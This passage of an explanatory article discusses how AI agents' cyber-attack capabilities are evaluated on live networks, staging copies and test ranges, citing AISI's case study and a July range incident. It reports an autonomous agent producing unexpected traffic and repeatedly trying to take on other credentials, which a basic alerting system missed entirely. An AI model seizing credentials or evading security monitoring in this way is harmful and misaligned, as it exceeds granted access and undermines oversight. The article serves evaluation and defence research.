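AISI's exercise provides evidence about detection, which Zero Energy could not. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't describe a team that tried to stop the agent, so it is unclear whether the alarms would have come early enough to do so.

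This is a case study, and its results can't be compared with a score. AISI used several models and says all of them found something worth fixing, but it gives no success rates. AISI chose this platform because it owned it, and a platform built by security-minded engineers may be better or worse protected than a typical company's. The project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, so other organisations could repeat it on their own systems. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study, done with AISI.

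### What live networks add, and why no two tests are the same

A live network contains the things that builders of test ranges find hardest to invent. Employees choose passwords, share files and ignore warnings in ways that a designer would be unlikely to think of. Old systems stay in use because something important depends on them. The network may also have a security team with other work to do, which is a more realistic opponent than no defender or an AI defender with no other task. A success on a live network is a success under real conditions, though it may not carry over to other networks or to the same network at another time.

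The same features prevent testers from repeating the test exactly. Staff join and leave, software updates automatically, and server load varies from day to day. The test also changes the network, because defenders learn from the first attempt and a responsible owner fixes each flaw as soon as somebody finds it.

Suppose a company's network has ten flaws. In March, a model finds six, and the company fixes them. In September, a better model finds three of the remaining four. Comparing the totals would rank the older model higher, even though the newer one found a larger share of a harder set. Testing both models at the same time would avoid this problem, but each model's changes to the network could then hinder or help the other.

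Testers also have to restrict agents more on live systems. If an agent deletes a file in a range, the testers can reset it, but the same mistake in a hospital could delay treatment. Even in AISI's own ranges, one realistic feature, internet access, led to the July incident and weeks of lost testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most evaluation work only around the end of September.

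A staging copy preserves the configuration mistakes of a real system, and the owner can let an agent attack it without putting users at risk. But it lacks real users and their documents and habits. AISI defines its platform in code, so it could probably rebuild the version from before the repairs and give every new model the same five-step problem. This would make the test repeatable, but the testers would already know a solution.
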